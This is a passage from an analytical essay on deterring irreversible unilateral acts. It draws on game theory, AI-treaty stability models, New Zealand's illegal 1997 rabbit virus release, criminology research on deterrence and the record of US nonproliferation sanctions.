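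The selection can still be worth having if it blocks far more bad acts than good ones, which depends on how many unilateral acts are good to begin with. The online essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that most have been good, and notes that the philosophers who described the curse concede that history does not clearly support their remedy. An early version of their paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), offers two explanations for a good record. People in the past may have been too deferential, so a bias towards acting alone did some good by correcting for it. Or humanity may have been lucky. Many separate gambles on science and invention could amount to a single large bet on progress, and winning one bet is weak evidence that it was wise.

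The explanations have different implications for penalties. If people are still too deferential, a heavy penalty will make them more so. If humanity was lucky, we have no reason to expect the luck to continue. The record also consists mostly of acts such as publishing a scientific theory, which others could dispute or ignore, so we may learn little from it about organisms that spread by themselves.

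### Would a rational actor need a penalty?

All these calculations assume that actors take their own estimates at face value. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that a rational altruist would not. Suppose that three scientists have each made the same dangerous discovery, publication is equally likely to be good or bad, and each scientist's private impression is right 75% of the time. One of them thinks that publication would be good. This scientist's choice matters only if the other two stay silent, because otherwise the discovery will be published anyway. If the other two follow their own impressions, their silence means that they both think publication would be bad. Two negative impressions outweigh one positive one, so the probability that publication is good falls from 75% to 25%. The scientist should therefore stay silent, and can reach this conclusion without consulting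 the others.

But the others can reason in the same way. If all three would stay silent whatever they thought, a scientist can learn nothing from their silence, and one with a positive impression should publish after all. The essay resolves this with an equilibrium in which those who favour publication publish only with a certain probability, low enough that each is indifferent between publishing and staying silent.

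In the essay's example, 15 people are each right 75% of the time and consider a mistaken publication as bad as a mistaken silence. If they naively follow their impressions, the chance that they publish something harmful is 99%. In the equilibrium, each person who favours publication publishes about 15% of the time, and the chance of a harmful publication falls to 43%. Adding more people hardly changes that figure, whereas the naive group's chance of a mistake approaches 100%. A majority vote of the 15 would be wrong less than 2% of the time. Acting rationally therefore reduces the risk considerably, but 43% is still far too high for a mistake that cannot be undone.

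Bostrom and colleagues compare this kind of correction to "bid shading", in which bidders at an auction offer less than their own estimate because the winner is usually the one who has overestimated most. In their example, the possible values of an act and the errors in people's estimates are both spread around zero with a standard deviation of 1. The best rule is to act only if your estimate exceeds 0.54 when two people could act, or 1 when four could. An expected penalty equal to that threshold would lead naive altruists to follow the same rule. On this view, a well-chosen penalty makes people as cautious as they would have been if they had thought harder.

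The case for a penalty is weaker if most people already make the correction, because adding a penalty would block too many good acts. The evidence that they do is mixed. The essay cites an experiment on juries and a study of government auctions in which people or firms did allow for what others' behaviour implied, though the theory predicted the juries' collective decisions less well. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can make the correction in practice, since it requires knowing how many others could act, and few real choices reduce to a single number. Someone considering an act that can happen only once also gets no practice, while bidders at auctions get repeated practice and lose money when they are wrong. Even if 14 of the 15 people correct for the curse, the one who does not may be enough for the act to happen.

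Armstrong adds that many institutions make the correction unnecessary. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually send it on for testing, because later trials are meant to catch dangerous drugs. An irreversible release has no later trial, so any correction must happen before it.

### When states weigh victory against catastrophe

States that have signed a treaty face a similar calculation, although they mostly want an advantage for themselves. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, of a series on tamper-resistant AI chips, model two powers that have agreed to limit AI development. Either could cheat in secret. Once the other side detects the cheating, it abandons the treaty as well, and both race. The treaty is stable if

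U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W | D) < 1

where keeping the treaty is worth 1, U(W) is the value of winning the race, P(doom) is the risk that the race ends in catastrophe for both, and P(W | D) is the chance that the side that cheats first wins. Losing and catastrophe are both worth zero. If winning is worth 1.5 and the risk of catastrophe is 10%, a state should keep the treaty unless it is at least 74% sure of winning. If winning is worth 2, the threshold falls to 56%.

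The only penalty for cheating in the formula is the race itself, which needs no court or judge willing to act. Inspectors help by catching the cheat before it has much of a lead, which keeps its chance of winning closer to 50%. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that states would probably prefer defeat by humans to destruction by AI, and that this makes cheating more tempting. If defeat is worth 0.3 instead of zero, the 74% threshold falls to about 68%.

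In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) extend this kind of analysis to two states of unequal strength that are deciding whether to pause work on superintelligence. They assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and let the harm from a catastrophe exceed the value of winning. If both states fear catastrophe enough, both pause. At some intermediate levels of fear, the leader pauses but the weaker state races because it sees a chance to overtake. A pause is easier to sustain when the states are unsure whether anyone can build a superintelligence than when they are certain it can be done.

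Both models depend on the danger that governments perceive. A state that is sure it can control the technology will put P(doom) near zero. In Aarne and Petrie's formula, if winning is worth 1.5, such a state would break the treaty if it thought its chance of winning was better than two in three.

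## Making punishment credible after the act is done

A penalty deters only people who believe that someone will impose it. If the act is irreversible, they have reason to doubt this, because punishing the offender would burden the community without undoing the harm.

Game theorists treat this as a two-stage game. The actor first decides whether to break the restraint, and the community then decides whether to punish. Suppose the actor gains 10 units from the act and the community loses 100, while punishment would take 30 from the actor and another 5 from the community. An actor who expected punishment would hold back. But once the act is done, the community loses 105 if it punishes and 100 if it forgives, so it forgives. The actor foresees this and goes ahead, even though detection is certain and the penalty is three times the gain.

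The 5 units could be the expense of a trial, the exports lost through trade sanctions or the casualties of a war. The argument assumes only that punishing involves some loss and brings no benefit. The most common reply is that it does bring a benefit, because it deters the next defector.

### Reputation with the next defector

The economist Reinhard Selten examined that reply in 1978 with a puzzle called the chain-store paradox. A chain store has branches in 20 towns. In each town in turn, a local rival decides whether to open a competing shop. If the rival opens, the store can share the market or start a price war. The store earns 5 if the rival stays out, 2 if they share and 0 in a price war. The rival earns 1, 2 and 0 in the same three cases. If the store fights the first three rivals and scares off the other 17, it earns 85 in total. If it always shares, it earns 40.

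Fighting looks sensible, but reasoning backward from the last town implies that the store will never fight. In the twentieth town, it has no later rivals to frighten, so it will share the market. The twentieth rival knows this whatever happened before, so a price war in the nineteenth town would frighten nobody either. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town, back to the first. Selten accepted the logic but admitted that he would fight anyway in the store's place.

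In 1982 two pairs of economists, David Kreps and Robert Wilson, and Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, showed that a little doubt rescues the threat. Suppose the rivals think there is a small chance that the store is a committed fighter, which will start a price war whatever it costs. An ordinary store then has a reason to fight early on, because sharing the market would reveal that it is ordinary. Take Kreps and Wilson's version, with a rival who would lose as much from a price war as it would gain from sharing, and a store for which keeping a rival out is worth more than a price war costs. The rival stays out if the probability that the store is a committed fighter exceeds

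(1/2)ⁿ

where n is the number of rivals still to decide, including this one. With ten to go, a probability of 0.1% is enough. With one to go, it has to be 50%.

A community that guards many similar restraints, such as a country that rules on new organisms every year, can therefore deter people even if they see only a slight chance that it would always punish. A community guarding against a single act, such as a grab for most of the Sun's energy, lacks this advantage because there would be no one left to deter afterward. In cases between these two, a defector can try to persuade everyone that the case is exceptional, so that forgiving it sets no precedent.

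### Tying the punisher's hands

Thomas Schelling, an economist who wrote much of the theory behind Cold War deterrence, argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that having fewer options can strengthen a bargainer. A threat to punish is more believable when the punisher cannot forgive. A government might stake its reputation on a public promise to punish, or give the case to a prosecutor who has no power to drop it.

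The community can also arrange to profit from punishing. If every party to a treaty deposited money with a neutral body, and a cheater's deposit were shared among the others, they would gain by declaring the breach. In the example above, confiscating a deposit of 20 at a cost of 5 would leave the community 15 better off than forgiving. This could work between states or companies, but not against a lone enthusiast with a laboratory, who would have signed no treaty and deposited no money.

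Automatic sanctions are the most familiar device, but whoever writes an automatic rule can usually change it. A 1994 US law gave the president almost no discretion and required sanctions on any additional country that tested a nuclear weapon. India tested on 11 and 13 May 1998, and Pakistan on 28 and 30 May. President Clinton promptly cut off most aid, arms sales and government credit to both, and the United States opposed international loans to them.

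Congress began easing the sanctions within two months. In mid-July it exempted credit for farm exports, just in time for American growers to compete for a Pakistani wheat order. In October it let the president waive most of the sanctions for a year. Clinton began to do so in November, partly because Pakistan was close to defaulting on its debts and few people wanted a country with nuclear weapons to go bankrupt. Congress removed the time limit on waivers in October 1999. On 22 September 2001, when the United States needed Pakistan's help in Afghanistan, President Bush lifted the remaining sanctions for the tests, although India and Pakistan had both kept their weapons.

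The law made the first stage of punishment credible, since the sanctions arrived on schedule, but it could not make them last. There were new reasons to relent every month, and the tests still could not be undone. Anyone weighing a similar threat should probably count only the first year or so of the penalty.

### Punishing out of anger

People sometimes punish even when they gain nothing from it. In an experiment by Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter, reported in *Altruistic punishment in humans* (2002), 240 students in groups of four could each contribute money to a common pool. Afterwards they could pay to punish one another, and each unit spent took three from the person punished. The groups changed every round, so nobody could expect to benefit later from punishing someone. Even so, 84% of the students punished at least once in six rounds. They mostly punished people who had contributed less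 than average, and contributions rose. Fehr and Gächter attribute much of the punishment to anger.

Anger helps make a threat credible because it lasts after punishment has stopped being useful. But the students were spending small sums, and their targets could not retaliate. The students also mostly agreed on who had behaved badly. When a defector acts on behalf of others, many of the people who would have to punish the defector may feel grateful rather than angry.

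### Is it rational to carry out a threat that has failed?

Philosophers have argued over whether a perfectly rational punisher could follow through. In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, Gregory Kavka (1978) imagined a country that can prevent a nuclear attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate, although retaliation would be a pointless slaughter. Kavka argued that forming the intention can be rational, and even right, while acting on it would be irrational and wrong. A fully rational and moral leader who understood this could not form the intention, because people cannot intend to do what they are sure they will have decisive reason not to do. The leader would first have to become less rational or less moral, or hand the decision to somebody else.

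In *Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality*, David Gauthier (1984) replied that an intention and the act that fulfils it are either both rational or both irrational. Suppose that in the two-stage game a sincere threat would cut the chance of the act from 50% to 10%. The community's expected loss would then fall from 50 to 10.5 (10% of 105). For Gauthier, it is rational to punish even if the threat fails, because punishing is part of the policy that gave the community these better prospects. Kavka would compare only the options left at that point, which are a loss of 105 from punishing and a loss of 100 from not punishing.

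Gauthier later retreated from his earlier view, holding in *Assure and Threaten* (1994) that honouring a commitment is rational only if it leaves you better off than if you had never made the commitment. Someone who has received help in exchange for a promise can pass this test by keeping the promise, but carrying out a failed threat does not pass, because the person who made it has already suffered the original harm and loses more by punishing.

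Kavka seems to be right about the moment of decision, but the actor only needs to predict what the punisher will do. That is difficult enough when the people who made the threat are still in office. A 10,000-year reflection would depend on officials punishing a defector to honour a threat their distant ancestors made. Those officials would have to be convinced by Gauthier's original argument that the threat was their policy too.

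### Taking first and daring others to respond

A fait accompli is a gain taken without permission in the hope that others will accept it rather than escalate. The political scientist Ahmer Tarar models this as a form of bargaining in which a state can seize what it wants instead of asking for it. In a simplified version, a defender holds territory worth 1 and a challenger seizes a share x. If the defender accepts this, it keeps 1 − x. If it fights, it has a probability p of winning all the territory and pays a cost c. It prefers to accept when

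x ≤ 1 − p + c

If a defender has an 80% chance of winning a war, and fighting would do it harm equal to 10% of the territory's value, it will accept losing up to 30% of the territory rather than fight. A challenger who knows these figures can take exactly that much without a war, but one who has to guess may take slightly too much and start one.

The defender fights because it may get the territory back. If the act is irreversible, fighting costs c and recovers nothing, so a defender that thinks only about this one loss will accept it, however large it is. A challenger that can make its gain permanent therefore lacks the reason Tarar's challenger has to limit what it takes.

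States take land by fait accompli much more often than they obtain it by threats. In *By Fait Accompli, Not Coercion*, Dan Altman counted 105 such seizures between 1918 and 2015, compared with 12 cases in which a state ceded territory under a public threat. Responses varied. Portugal never tried to retake Goa after India seized it in 1961, but Britain recaptured the Falkland Islands from Argentina in 1982. India drove out the Pakistani troops who had occupied heights near Kargil in 1999, and outside powers answered Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014 with sanctions.

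The figures show how states have gained land, but they do not measure how often the fear of retaliation deters states. They omit cases where a government wanted a province but left it alone for fear of war, and cases where a state conceded territory after a private warning. Land can also change hands again, so the figures may understate how tempting a permanent gain would be.

Some states try to make a military response unavoidable by placing a small force where an invader would have to attack it. Schelling's example of such a tripwire was the Western garrison in West Berlin. It could not have stopped the Soviet army, but in his view the deaths of American soldiers would have made it politically impossible for the United States to stay out.

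Critics doubt that killing a country's troops abroad makes it more likely to retaliate. The United States withdrew from Lebanon after a bombing killed 241 of its service members in 1983, and from Somalia after 18 soldiers died in Mogadishu in 1993. An invader may also expect to win so quickly that the defender decides that reversing the result isn't worth a war. West Berlin is weak evidence that a small garrison deters invasion, because documents from the Soviet side suggest that Moscow was not planning to invade. The critics would rather station enough troops to hold the ground, which is deterrence by denial.

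The Falklands had a small garrison of Royal Marines, and the Argentine forces had orders to avoid killing them, apparently so that the garrison would not act as a tripwire for war. Britain sent a fleet anyway, which showed that it was willing to fight, but Argentina had not believed this beforehand. Deterrence requires the attacker to believe in the punisher's willingness, and if the act is irreversible, demonstrating that willingness afterward cannot undo the harm.

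### The New Zealand rabbit virus

After rabbit calicivirus was released illegally in New Zealand in 1997, the government had to decide whether to punish an act it could not reverse. Rabbits had stripped large areas of the South Island, and the New Zealand and Australian governments had been studying the virus together since 1991. Cooke and Fenner (2002), in *Rabbit haemorrhagic disease and the biological control of wild rabbits*, describe how it escaped from a quarantined trial on an Australian island in 1995. Within weeks Australia gave up trying to contain it, and a year later it began official releases. New Zealand's farmers therefore had a recent example of a government accepting the virus once it was loose, although the Australian escape was accidental.

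A group that included regional councils applied in mid-1996 to release rabbit calicivirus in New Zealand, according to Te Ara, the country's official online encyclopedia. Peter O'Hara, the deputy director-general of agriculture, refused on 2 July 1997. He told *New Zealand Geographic* for its article *A virus to cure a plague* that he had been shocked when he visited the worst farms, but he doubted that the virus would work in the local climate. The agriculture minister, Lockwood Smith, warned him that farmers would now probably bring it in themselves. The Parliamentary Commissioner for the Environment's *The Rabbit Calicivirus Disease (RCD) Saga* (1998) concludes that the virus was probably already in the country before officials announced the refusal.

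The farmers who received the virus wanted to infect as many rabbits as possible before anyone noticed. They bred it in captured rabbits, liquefied the organs in kitchen blenders and put the mixture on carrots and oats. One of them, Donald Young, was expecting a council team to poison the rabbits on his land and could not cancel the visit without arousing suspicion. He dribbled his remaining virus onto ten tonnes of the council's feed, and council staff unknowingly spread it over more than 1,000 hectares.

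The agriculture ministry confirmed the outbreak on 23 August. It sealed off four farms, and police searched vehicles at roadblocks. The Otago Daily Times reported that importing an unwanted organism carried up to five years in jail, and that ministry staff were privately calling eradication impossible. At an emergency meeting in the town of Cromwell, politicians asked how the virus had arrived, and nobody would tell them.

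Smith then offered immunity from prosecution to people who had spread the virus, in exchange for information. The prime minister, Jim Bolger, supported him, saying that "there are offences against the law you can understand". The two-stage game leaves out the bargain Smith proposed. After a release, the people who know most about where the organism has gone are often the ones who released it, and a government may have to give up punishing them to get that information. Because forgiveness then brings a benefit, the threat of punishment becomes even less credible.

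In September 1997 the New Zealand government made it legal to possess and spread rabbit calicivirus. The *Biosecurity (Rabbit Calicivirus) Amendment Act 1998*, which became law on 27 March 1998, deemed the virus established in the country since 24 September 1997 and retroactively validated the government's regulations. The New Zealand Association of Scientists protested that criminals should not benefit from their crimes. By mid-1998 a local company had a permit to sell the virus.

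There is no sign that the authorities prosecuted anyone. Investigators never identified the smuggler. About a decade later, several farmers admitted to New Zealand Geographic that they had spread the virus, and the magazine's detailed account mentions no charges against them. One group was still nervous and asked how they could be sure of not being prosecuted. The reporter, who had spoken to the head of Biosecurity New Zealand, assured them that there would be no legal consequences.

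Their nervousness suggests that they had not assumed they would be forgiven. They had worked at night, hidden their rabbits and pleaded ignorance, and people content to go to prison would have had no reason to do so. The threat of jail was believable enough to make them secretive, and their neighbours' silence protected them.

The Parliamentary Commissioner for the Environment considered the illegal import "highly probable" given the history of rabbit control. Over 18 years, governments had shifted the cost of control onto farmers while ministers and officials encouraged them to hope for a biological solution. The Commissioner argued that biosecurity laws depend largely on people thinking them fair, and that the threat of punishment was unlikely to stop someone from importing a similar organism, even under the heavier penalties of the Hazardous Substances and New Organisms Act 1996. This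 history must also have made it awkward for the government to jail people it had helped make desperate.

The act was also easier to forgive because it had no obvious ill effects. Cooke and Fenner report that the virus killed about half of the rabbits within six weeks at the sites that researchers monitored carefully. If it had killed kiwis instead, voters might have demanded trials. The government had a reputation to protect, since it would have to rule on other organisms in future, but it apparently did not think this was worth a fight with its own farmers. Bruce Jolly, one of those who spread the virus, told New Zealand Geographic that he would do it again.

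A culprit can be forgiven even after being identified. In June 1952 Paul-Félix Armand-Delille, a retired French doctor, infected two rabbits with the myxoma virus to clear his walled estate near Dreux. The disease escaped and killed most of the wild rabbits in France, then spread across much of Europe. Hunters and rabbit breeders were furious, but farmers and foresters were delighted. A court reportedly fined Armand-Delille 5,000 francs, about $14 at the time, and in 1956 he reportedly received a medal with his portrait on one side and a dead rabbit on the other. Everyone knew who he was and the courts were working normally, so a low chance of being caught cannot explain why his punishment was so light.

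## Judging how much punishment deters from crime and nuclear records

The threat of jail did not stop New Zealand's farmers, but an enforcer cannot judge from one failure how often such threats work. Ordinary crime has a much longer record, with hundreds of studies. The record on nuclear weapons is short, but deciding to build one is closer to an irreversible defection than a burglary is.

### Certainty, severity and speed

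Criminologists divide the threat of punishment into three parts. Certainty is the probability that an offender will face a sanction, severity is how bad the sanction is, and speed, or "celerity", is how soon it follows the crime. In the eighteenth century, the Italian philosopher Cesare Beccaria argued that a moderate but certain penalty makes a stronger impression than a cruel one. Nagin mostly agrees in *Deterrence*, a review of the modern evidence, but concludes more specifically that the chance of being caught by the police deters people much more than the severity of what follows.

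Early studies could not establish how much punishment deters crime. They compared crime rates with the use of prison in different American states, but prison can reduce crime by locking offenders up as well as by deterring others, and a rise in crime can also increase the number of people in prison. Nagin therefore relies on a few studies with comparisons that better separate these effects.

One way to judge how much punishment deters crime is to compare offending just before and just after people turn 18. In Florida, offenders move from juvenile to adult courts at that age, and the punishment for most crimes becomes much harsher and more likely. If that deterred them, offending should drop abruptly at 18. David Lee and Justin McCrary found a drop so small that it could easily have been chance. Randi Hjalmarsson, using a national survey, found that young men did notice the change. Their average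 estimate of the chance of going to jail for stealing a car rose by 5.2 percentage points when they legally became adults, but there was no convincing evidence that they committed fewer crimes.

California's "three strikes" law, under which a third conviction for a serious offence could bring 25 years or more in prison, had some deterrent effect. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok compared people who had two strikes with similar people who had been tried for a second strike but convicted of something less serious. Arrest rates were about 20% lower among those with two strikes. Nagin calls this a moderate effect and notes that the prison terms probably cost far more than the avoided crimes would have. In Richmond, Virginia, a programme of longer federal sentences for gun crimes had no apparent effect on homicide.

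Short jail sentences can be a powerful deterrent. In a randomised trial with people who had not paid court fines, the threat of an imminent, brief spell in jail persuaded many to pay. The researchers called this "the miracle of the cells". Nagin concludes that most of a sentence's deterrent effect comes from its first part, and that adding years to an already long sentence achieves little. The trial also shows that a certain consequence must be unpleasant to deter people.

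The evidence on policing is stronger. When German forces arrested the entire Danish police force in September 1944, robberies rose sharply, while fraud, which visible policing affects less, changed less. In a later randomised experiment, American police roughly doubled their patrols at high-crime places, and crime calls fell by 6% to 13%. Seven of nine evaluations of similar schemes found significant reductions.

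Nagin thinks that police deter mainly as "sentinels", whose presence persuades people not to attempt a crime. There is much less evidence that faster responses or better detective work deter crime. This matters for irreversible acts, because a police officer on the corner can interrupt a robbery as well as arrest the robber. Some of what criminologists call certainty is therefore deterrence by denial. Their findings support guarding a laboratory more than they support promising to find the culprit after a release.

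Nearly all the evidence that certain punishment deters crime concerns the chance of arrest, not the later chances of prosecution, conviction and a sentence. According to Nagin, the research does not address whether laws that require prison after an arrest deter anyone, so an enforcer should not assume that a stricter court would work as well as an extra inspector.

Speed is the least understood of the three. Tyler (2025) ranks it behind certainty but ahead of severity. Nagin points out that it is unclear in theory whether faster punishment deters more or less, since someone facing prison may prefer to get it over with. Project HOPE, a Hawaiian probation court, tried to combine speed with certainty by answering every violation with an immediate, short jail term. *Revisiting the effectiveness of HOPE/swift-certain-fair supervision programs* reports that advocates kept promoting the model after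 a 2016 experiment in four places produced negative results.

Every real punishment has all three of these parts, but researchers usually study one at a time. Daniel Mears and Mark Stafford, in the *Introduction* to their 2025 book on deterrence theory, argue that this is why criminologists still cannot say when punishment deters. They see no consistent evidence that policies based on deterrence make society appreciably safer. They are more pessimistic than Nagin is about policing, but they agree with him about harsh penalties that offenders are unlikely to face. *Getting Deterrence Right* (Cambridge University Press, 2025) explains that greater severity may do almost nothing when certainty is low.

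### The death penalty and the largest reviews

Murder cannot be undone, and the United States has tried to deter it with the most severe penalty available, death. Researchers have spent decades trying to measure the effect. In *Deterrence and the Death Penalty* (2012), a National Research Council committee chaired by Nagin reviewed the studies published since American executions resumed after 1976. The committee concluded that these studies could not show whether capital punishment increases homicide, decreases it or makes no difference, and that nobody should use them to decide policy.

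The committee had two main reasons. First, a murderer who escapes execution still faces a long prison term, so the useful question is whether the death penalty deters more than, say, life without parole. None of the studies accounted for the effect of those other punishments. Second, researchers knew nothing about how potential murderers perceive the risk of execution. An enforcer who adds the death penalty to a life sentence therefore can't tell from these studies whether it will deter more murders.

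*Is Deterrence Effective?* (Dolling, Entorf and colleagues, 2009) pooled the results of 700 studies of deterrence. It found the clearest effects for minor crimes and breaches of administrative rules, and no sign that the death penalty deterred homicide. This is evidence against the idea that deterrence grows with the seriousness of the act, although pooling studies cannot correct their faults.

Threats work better when they are aimed at a few known people. In Boston's Operation Ceasefire, police summoned members of violent youth gangs to meetings and told them that if anyone in a gang committed serious violence, the whole gang would face every penalty the law allowed, including prosecution for unrelated drug offences. *Focused deterrence can reduce crime*, a review of 50 evaluations of such schemes, found 23% less crime on average than in the comparison groups. The method depends on knowing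 who the likely offenders are, as Boston's police did. That condition was not met in Dreux, where nobody had reason to watch a retired doctor with two rabbits.

### How the threat of sanctions kept states from seeking the bomb

Between 1960 and 1980 nearly a dozen countries began programmes to develop nuclear weapons. In the decades that followed, only Iran and Iraq did, according to Nicholas Miller, a political scientist at Brown University. Scholars often date the start of North Korea's programme to about 1980, on the boundary between the two periods. Miller gives much of the credit for the decline to American sanctions, although sanctions have a poor reputation for stopping nuclear programmes.

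Miller's book *Stopping the Bomb* (2018) counts 22 cases in which the United States imposed sanctions on a nuclear programme already under way. The sanctions succeeded in three, or about 14%. *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), an earlier article by Miller, explains why such a figure understates how well the threat of sanctions deters. Governments consider the risk of sanctions before they start a programme, and those with the most to lose never start one, so they are never sanctioned. Most of the governments that are sanctioned had already decided that a bomb was worth the sanctions.

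This is a selection effect, meaning that the cases an observer can see differ systematically from those that are missing. Imagine 20 governments that want a bomb. Fifteen would lose more from sanctions than they would gain from the bomb, and the other five would lose less. If all 20 know this, the 15 never start, and the five start and carry on under sanctions. Sanctions then fail in all five recorded cases, even though the threat of them stopped three quarters of the governments. Counting speeding tickets misleads in the same way, because it leaves out the drivers who slowed down.

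Miller argues that for a threat of punishment to work, it must be believable and the country must depend on the United States for trade, aid or military protection. Before the mid-1970s, Washington seldom punished countries for seeking the bomb. India's 1974 nuclear test alarmed Congress, which began passing laws that required penalties. If Miller is right, dependence on the United States should discourage nuclear programmes mainly after those laws were passed.

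To test this, Miller used a worldwide sample of countries from 1950 to 2000, a new data set of American sanctions, and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan. The statistics fit the prediction. In *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation*, the doctoral thesis behind the article, Miller concludes that the deterrent effect largely accounts for the decline in new programmes. The number of new programmes fell by roughly 80% between the two periods, and sanctions can have caused at most that much of a fall unless other factors would have raised the number.

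The exceptions also fit this explanation, since imposed sanctions should work when a government has underestimated their likelihood or severity. South Korea and Taiwan started their programmes before the new laws, when they had little reason to expect punishment, and gave them up under American pressure. Iraq, and for a time Iran, backed down after many countries joined the sanctions, which made them more painful than either government probably expected.

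A civilian nuclear industry can make a country easier to deter. Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, finds that countries with nuclear power are no more likely than others to seek nuclear weapons. Their reactors bring in inspectors, and these countries have more to lose from sanctions. With other technologies too, an enforcer may gain information and influence by licensing work that people would hate to lose.

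### Objections to Miller's explanation

In the 1970s, the main exporters of nuclear technology began to coordinate their controls just as Congress was passing its laws. In *Roundtable XI-9* (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019), a debate with Miller about the book, reviewers Julia Macdonald and Jayita Sarkar thought it neglected the supply of nuclear technology. Miller replies that export controls cannot explain which countries stopped. No country firmly aligned with the United States has started a weapons programme since the late 1970s, but several others have, even though the Soviet Union also belonged to the exporters' group.

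This is a good answer, but supply still matters. Miller also notes that before 1980 European allies sold sensitive technology to seven countries, including Pakistan and Iraq, and that there are no clear cases of European governments doing so afterwards. Miller attributes this change partly to American pressure. If so, the sanctions policy discouraged sellers as well as buyers, and some of its success came from denying countries the means to build weapons.

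The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which most states promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, is another possible cause. It took effect in 1970, so another reviewer, Matthew Fuhrmann, wondered whether Miller's comparison of the years before and after 1976 partly measures the treaty's effect. When Miller included both factors in the statistical analysis, joining the treaty and depending on the United States each made a country significantly less likely to seek the bomb. Libya, Pakistan, South Korea and South Africa all began programmes between 1970 and 1976, which suggests that the treaty was not enough. But six years is a short time in which to judge it, and Miller accepts that its effect is hard to isolate.

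The effect of American protection is harder to separate from the effect of American threats. A country that hosts US troops has more to lose from sanctions but also less need for a bomb. The timing supports Miller, because the United States was already protecting South Korea and Taiwan when they started their programmes. But both had come to doubt that protection, and a more reliable guarantee might have kept them from starting, even without a threat of sanctions. In practice protection and threats work together, because the sanction such a country fears most is losing US protection.

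Sarkar also objects that Washington enforced its policy selectively. It tolerated Pakistan's programme while it needed Pakistani help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan, and it waived restrictions so that India could receive nuclear fuel. Miller concedes the inconsistency but maintains that threats and sanctions became much more common, even against allies. Macdonald criticises the evidence, because Miller mostly infers what governments feared from what they did. Taiwan, for example, might have believed the threats but hoped to keep its work secret. Miller agrees that more documents from inside these governments would have improved the book.

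So few countries have sought nuclear weapons that one or two new cases could change what the record suggests about deterrence. Highsmith (2023) notes that the United States has not had to sanction a partner's government over nuclear weapons since India and Pakistan tested theirs in 1998. That could mean that the threat of sanctions works, or that no partner has challenged it. *Liberal Norms or Coercive Counterproliferation* (2025) finds that American efforts to discourage South Korea's renewed interest in a bomb have only partly succeeded. It also points out that the United States accommodated Israel and India, so South Korea has some reason to expect the same. Bell (2023) attributes the past success of American policy to the country's economic and military power and to agreement between its political parties, neither of which is guaranteed to last.

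### Why sanctions must end when the target complies

A threat of punishment includes a promise not to punish people who obey. If a country expects sanctions whatever it does, they give it no reason to stop. Its incentive to comply is

(s₁ − s₀)·c

where c is the cost of the sanctions, s₁ is the probability of facing them if it continues its programme, and s₀ is the probability of facing them if it stops. Suppose that the programme is worth 5 to the government, sanctions would cost 10, and s₁ is 90%. If s₀ is 10%, the incentive to stop is 8 and the government should give up. If s₀ is 60%, the incentive is only 3, and it should carry on. Polinsky and Shavell's argument about convicting the innocent has the same logic.

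*The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019), Miller's commentary for the Washington think tank CNAS, argues that the United States has repeatedly broken this promise. Iraq dismantled its weapons of mass destruction programmes after the 1991 Gulf War, but crippling sanctions remained, and the United States invaded in 2003. Libya gave up its programme in 2003 in return for sanctions relief and informal security assurances. Eight years later, the United States backed the air campaign that helped overthrow Libya's leader, Muammar Qaddafi.

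North Korea froze its plutonium production for eight years under a 1994 agreement, while the United States repeatedly delayed the benefits it had promised. North Korea then secretly began to enrich uranium, and the agreement collapsed. Brookings' *Will Putin's invasion spur nuclear proliferation?* notes that Iran accepted strict limits on enrichment in 2015 in exchange for relief from sanctions. In 2018 the United States withdrew from the deal and reimposed sanctions despite evidence that Iran was complying. By the eve of the 2025 war, Iran was very close to having weapons-grade uranium.

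These cases do not prove that broken promises cause proliferation. Iraq had obstructed inspectors, which made its disarmament hard to believe, and Qaddafi faced an uprising that had nothing to do with nuclear weapons. But seeing how the others fared may be enough to discourage a government from disarming today. Washington made the opposite mistake with India and Pakistan, lifting sanctions while both kept their weapons. Both mistakes narrow the gap between s₁ and s₀.

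Miller suggests giving Congress a chance to vote against a nuclear deal at the start, so that the next government is less likely to abandon it. Relief should also come quickly, perhaps with government credit for exporters, without waiting for every other dispute to be settled. Rewards also need careful design. Andrew Coe, one of the roundtable's reviewers, points out that American offers failed to sway France and Pakistan because both expected to get the benefits anyway.

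For an act that nobody can undo, the promise matters most during the preparation, while the actor can still comply by stopping.

### Acts that need to succeed only once

Repeat offending makes punishment for ordinary crime more likely. Arnold Ventures, an American philanthropy, reports that police often solve fewer than 15% of property crimes. A burglar with an independent 15% chance of arrest each time has about an 80% chance of being arrested at least once in ten burglaries, compared with 15% for someone who needs to act only once.

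The measured effects also look much smaller when any of ten people might release a dangerous organism. If each has a 10% chance of doing so, the chance of at least one release is 65%. A threat that cut each person's chance by 23%, the average effect of focused deterrence on crime, would lower the overall chance only to 55%. An 80% cut, like the fall in new nuclear programmes, would lower it to 18%. Lowering it to 1% would require a 99% cut in each person's chance, and neither the crime record nor the nuclear record shows a reduction close to that size.

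Some differences favour the enforcer. NIJ's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a summary by the research arm of the US Justice Department, says long sentences deter weakly partly because criminals don't know the penalties. A government or a professional biologist planning for years would probably look them up, so severity might matter more to them than it does to a car thief. Preparation also takes time and leaves traces. American sanctions could threaten a nuclear programme years before it produced a weapon, so they did not depend on anyone being willing to punish a finished act.

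Other differences favour the defector. Nagin suggests that people fear arrest partly because of what their family, friends and employers will think, which may harm them more than the sentence. That fear is weaker for someone whose neighbours approve of the act, as the farmers' neighbours did.

In both records, threats also seem to work best on people with something to lose, such as a career or American protection. The Niskanen Center's *Certainty as a Foundation for Justice* treats this difference as an advantage, because reliable enforcement deters people who were only slightly tempted and lets the authorities spend their limited resources on the few who remain. If the act is irreversible, the authorities would have to stop every one of those few, though a smaller group is easier to watch.

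## Recognising actors who will accept the penalty

The few people who go ahead despite a serious threat of punishment do so for different reasons. Some welcome the punishment, and others do not expect to live long enough to face a court. An enforcer who knows what kinds of people to expect has a better chance of noticing them in time and of finding something other than prison that might stop them.

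### Four reasons to defy a threat

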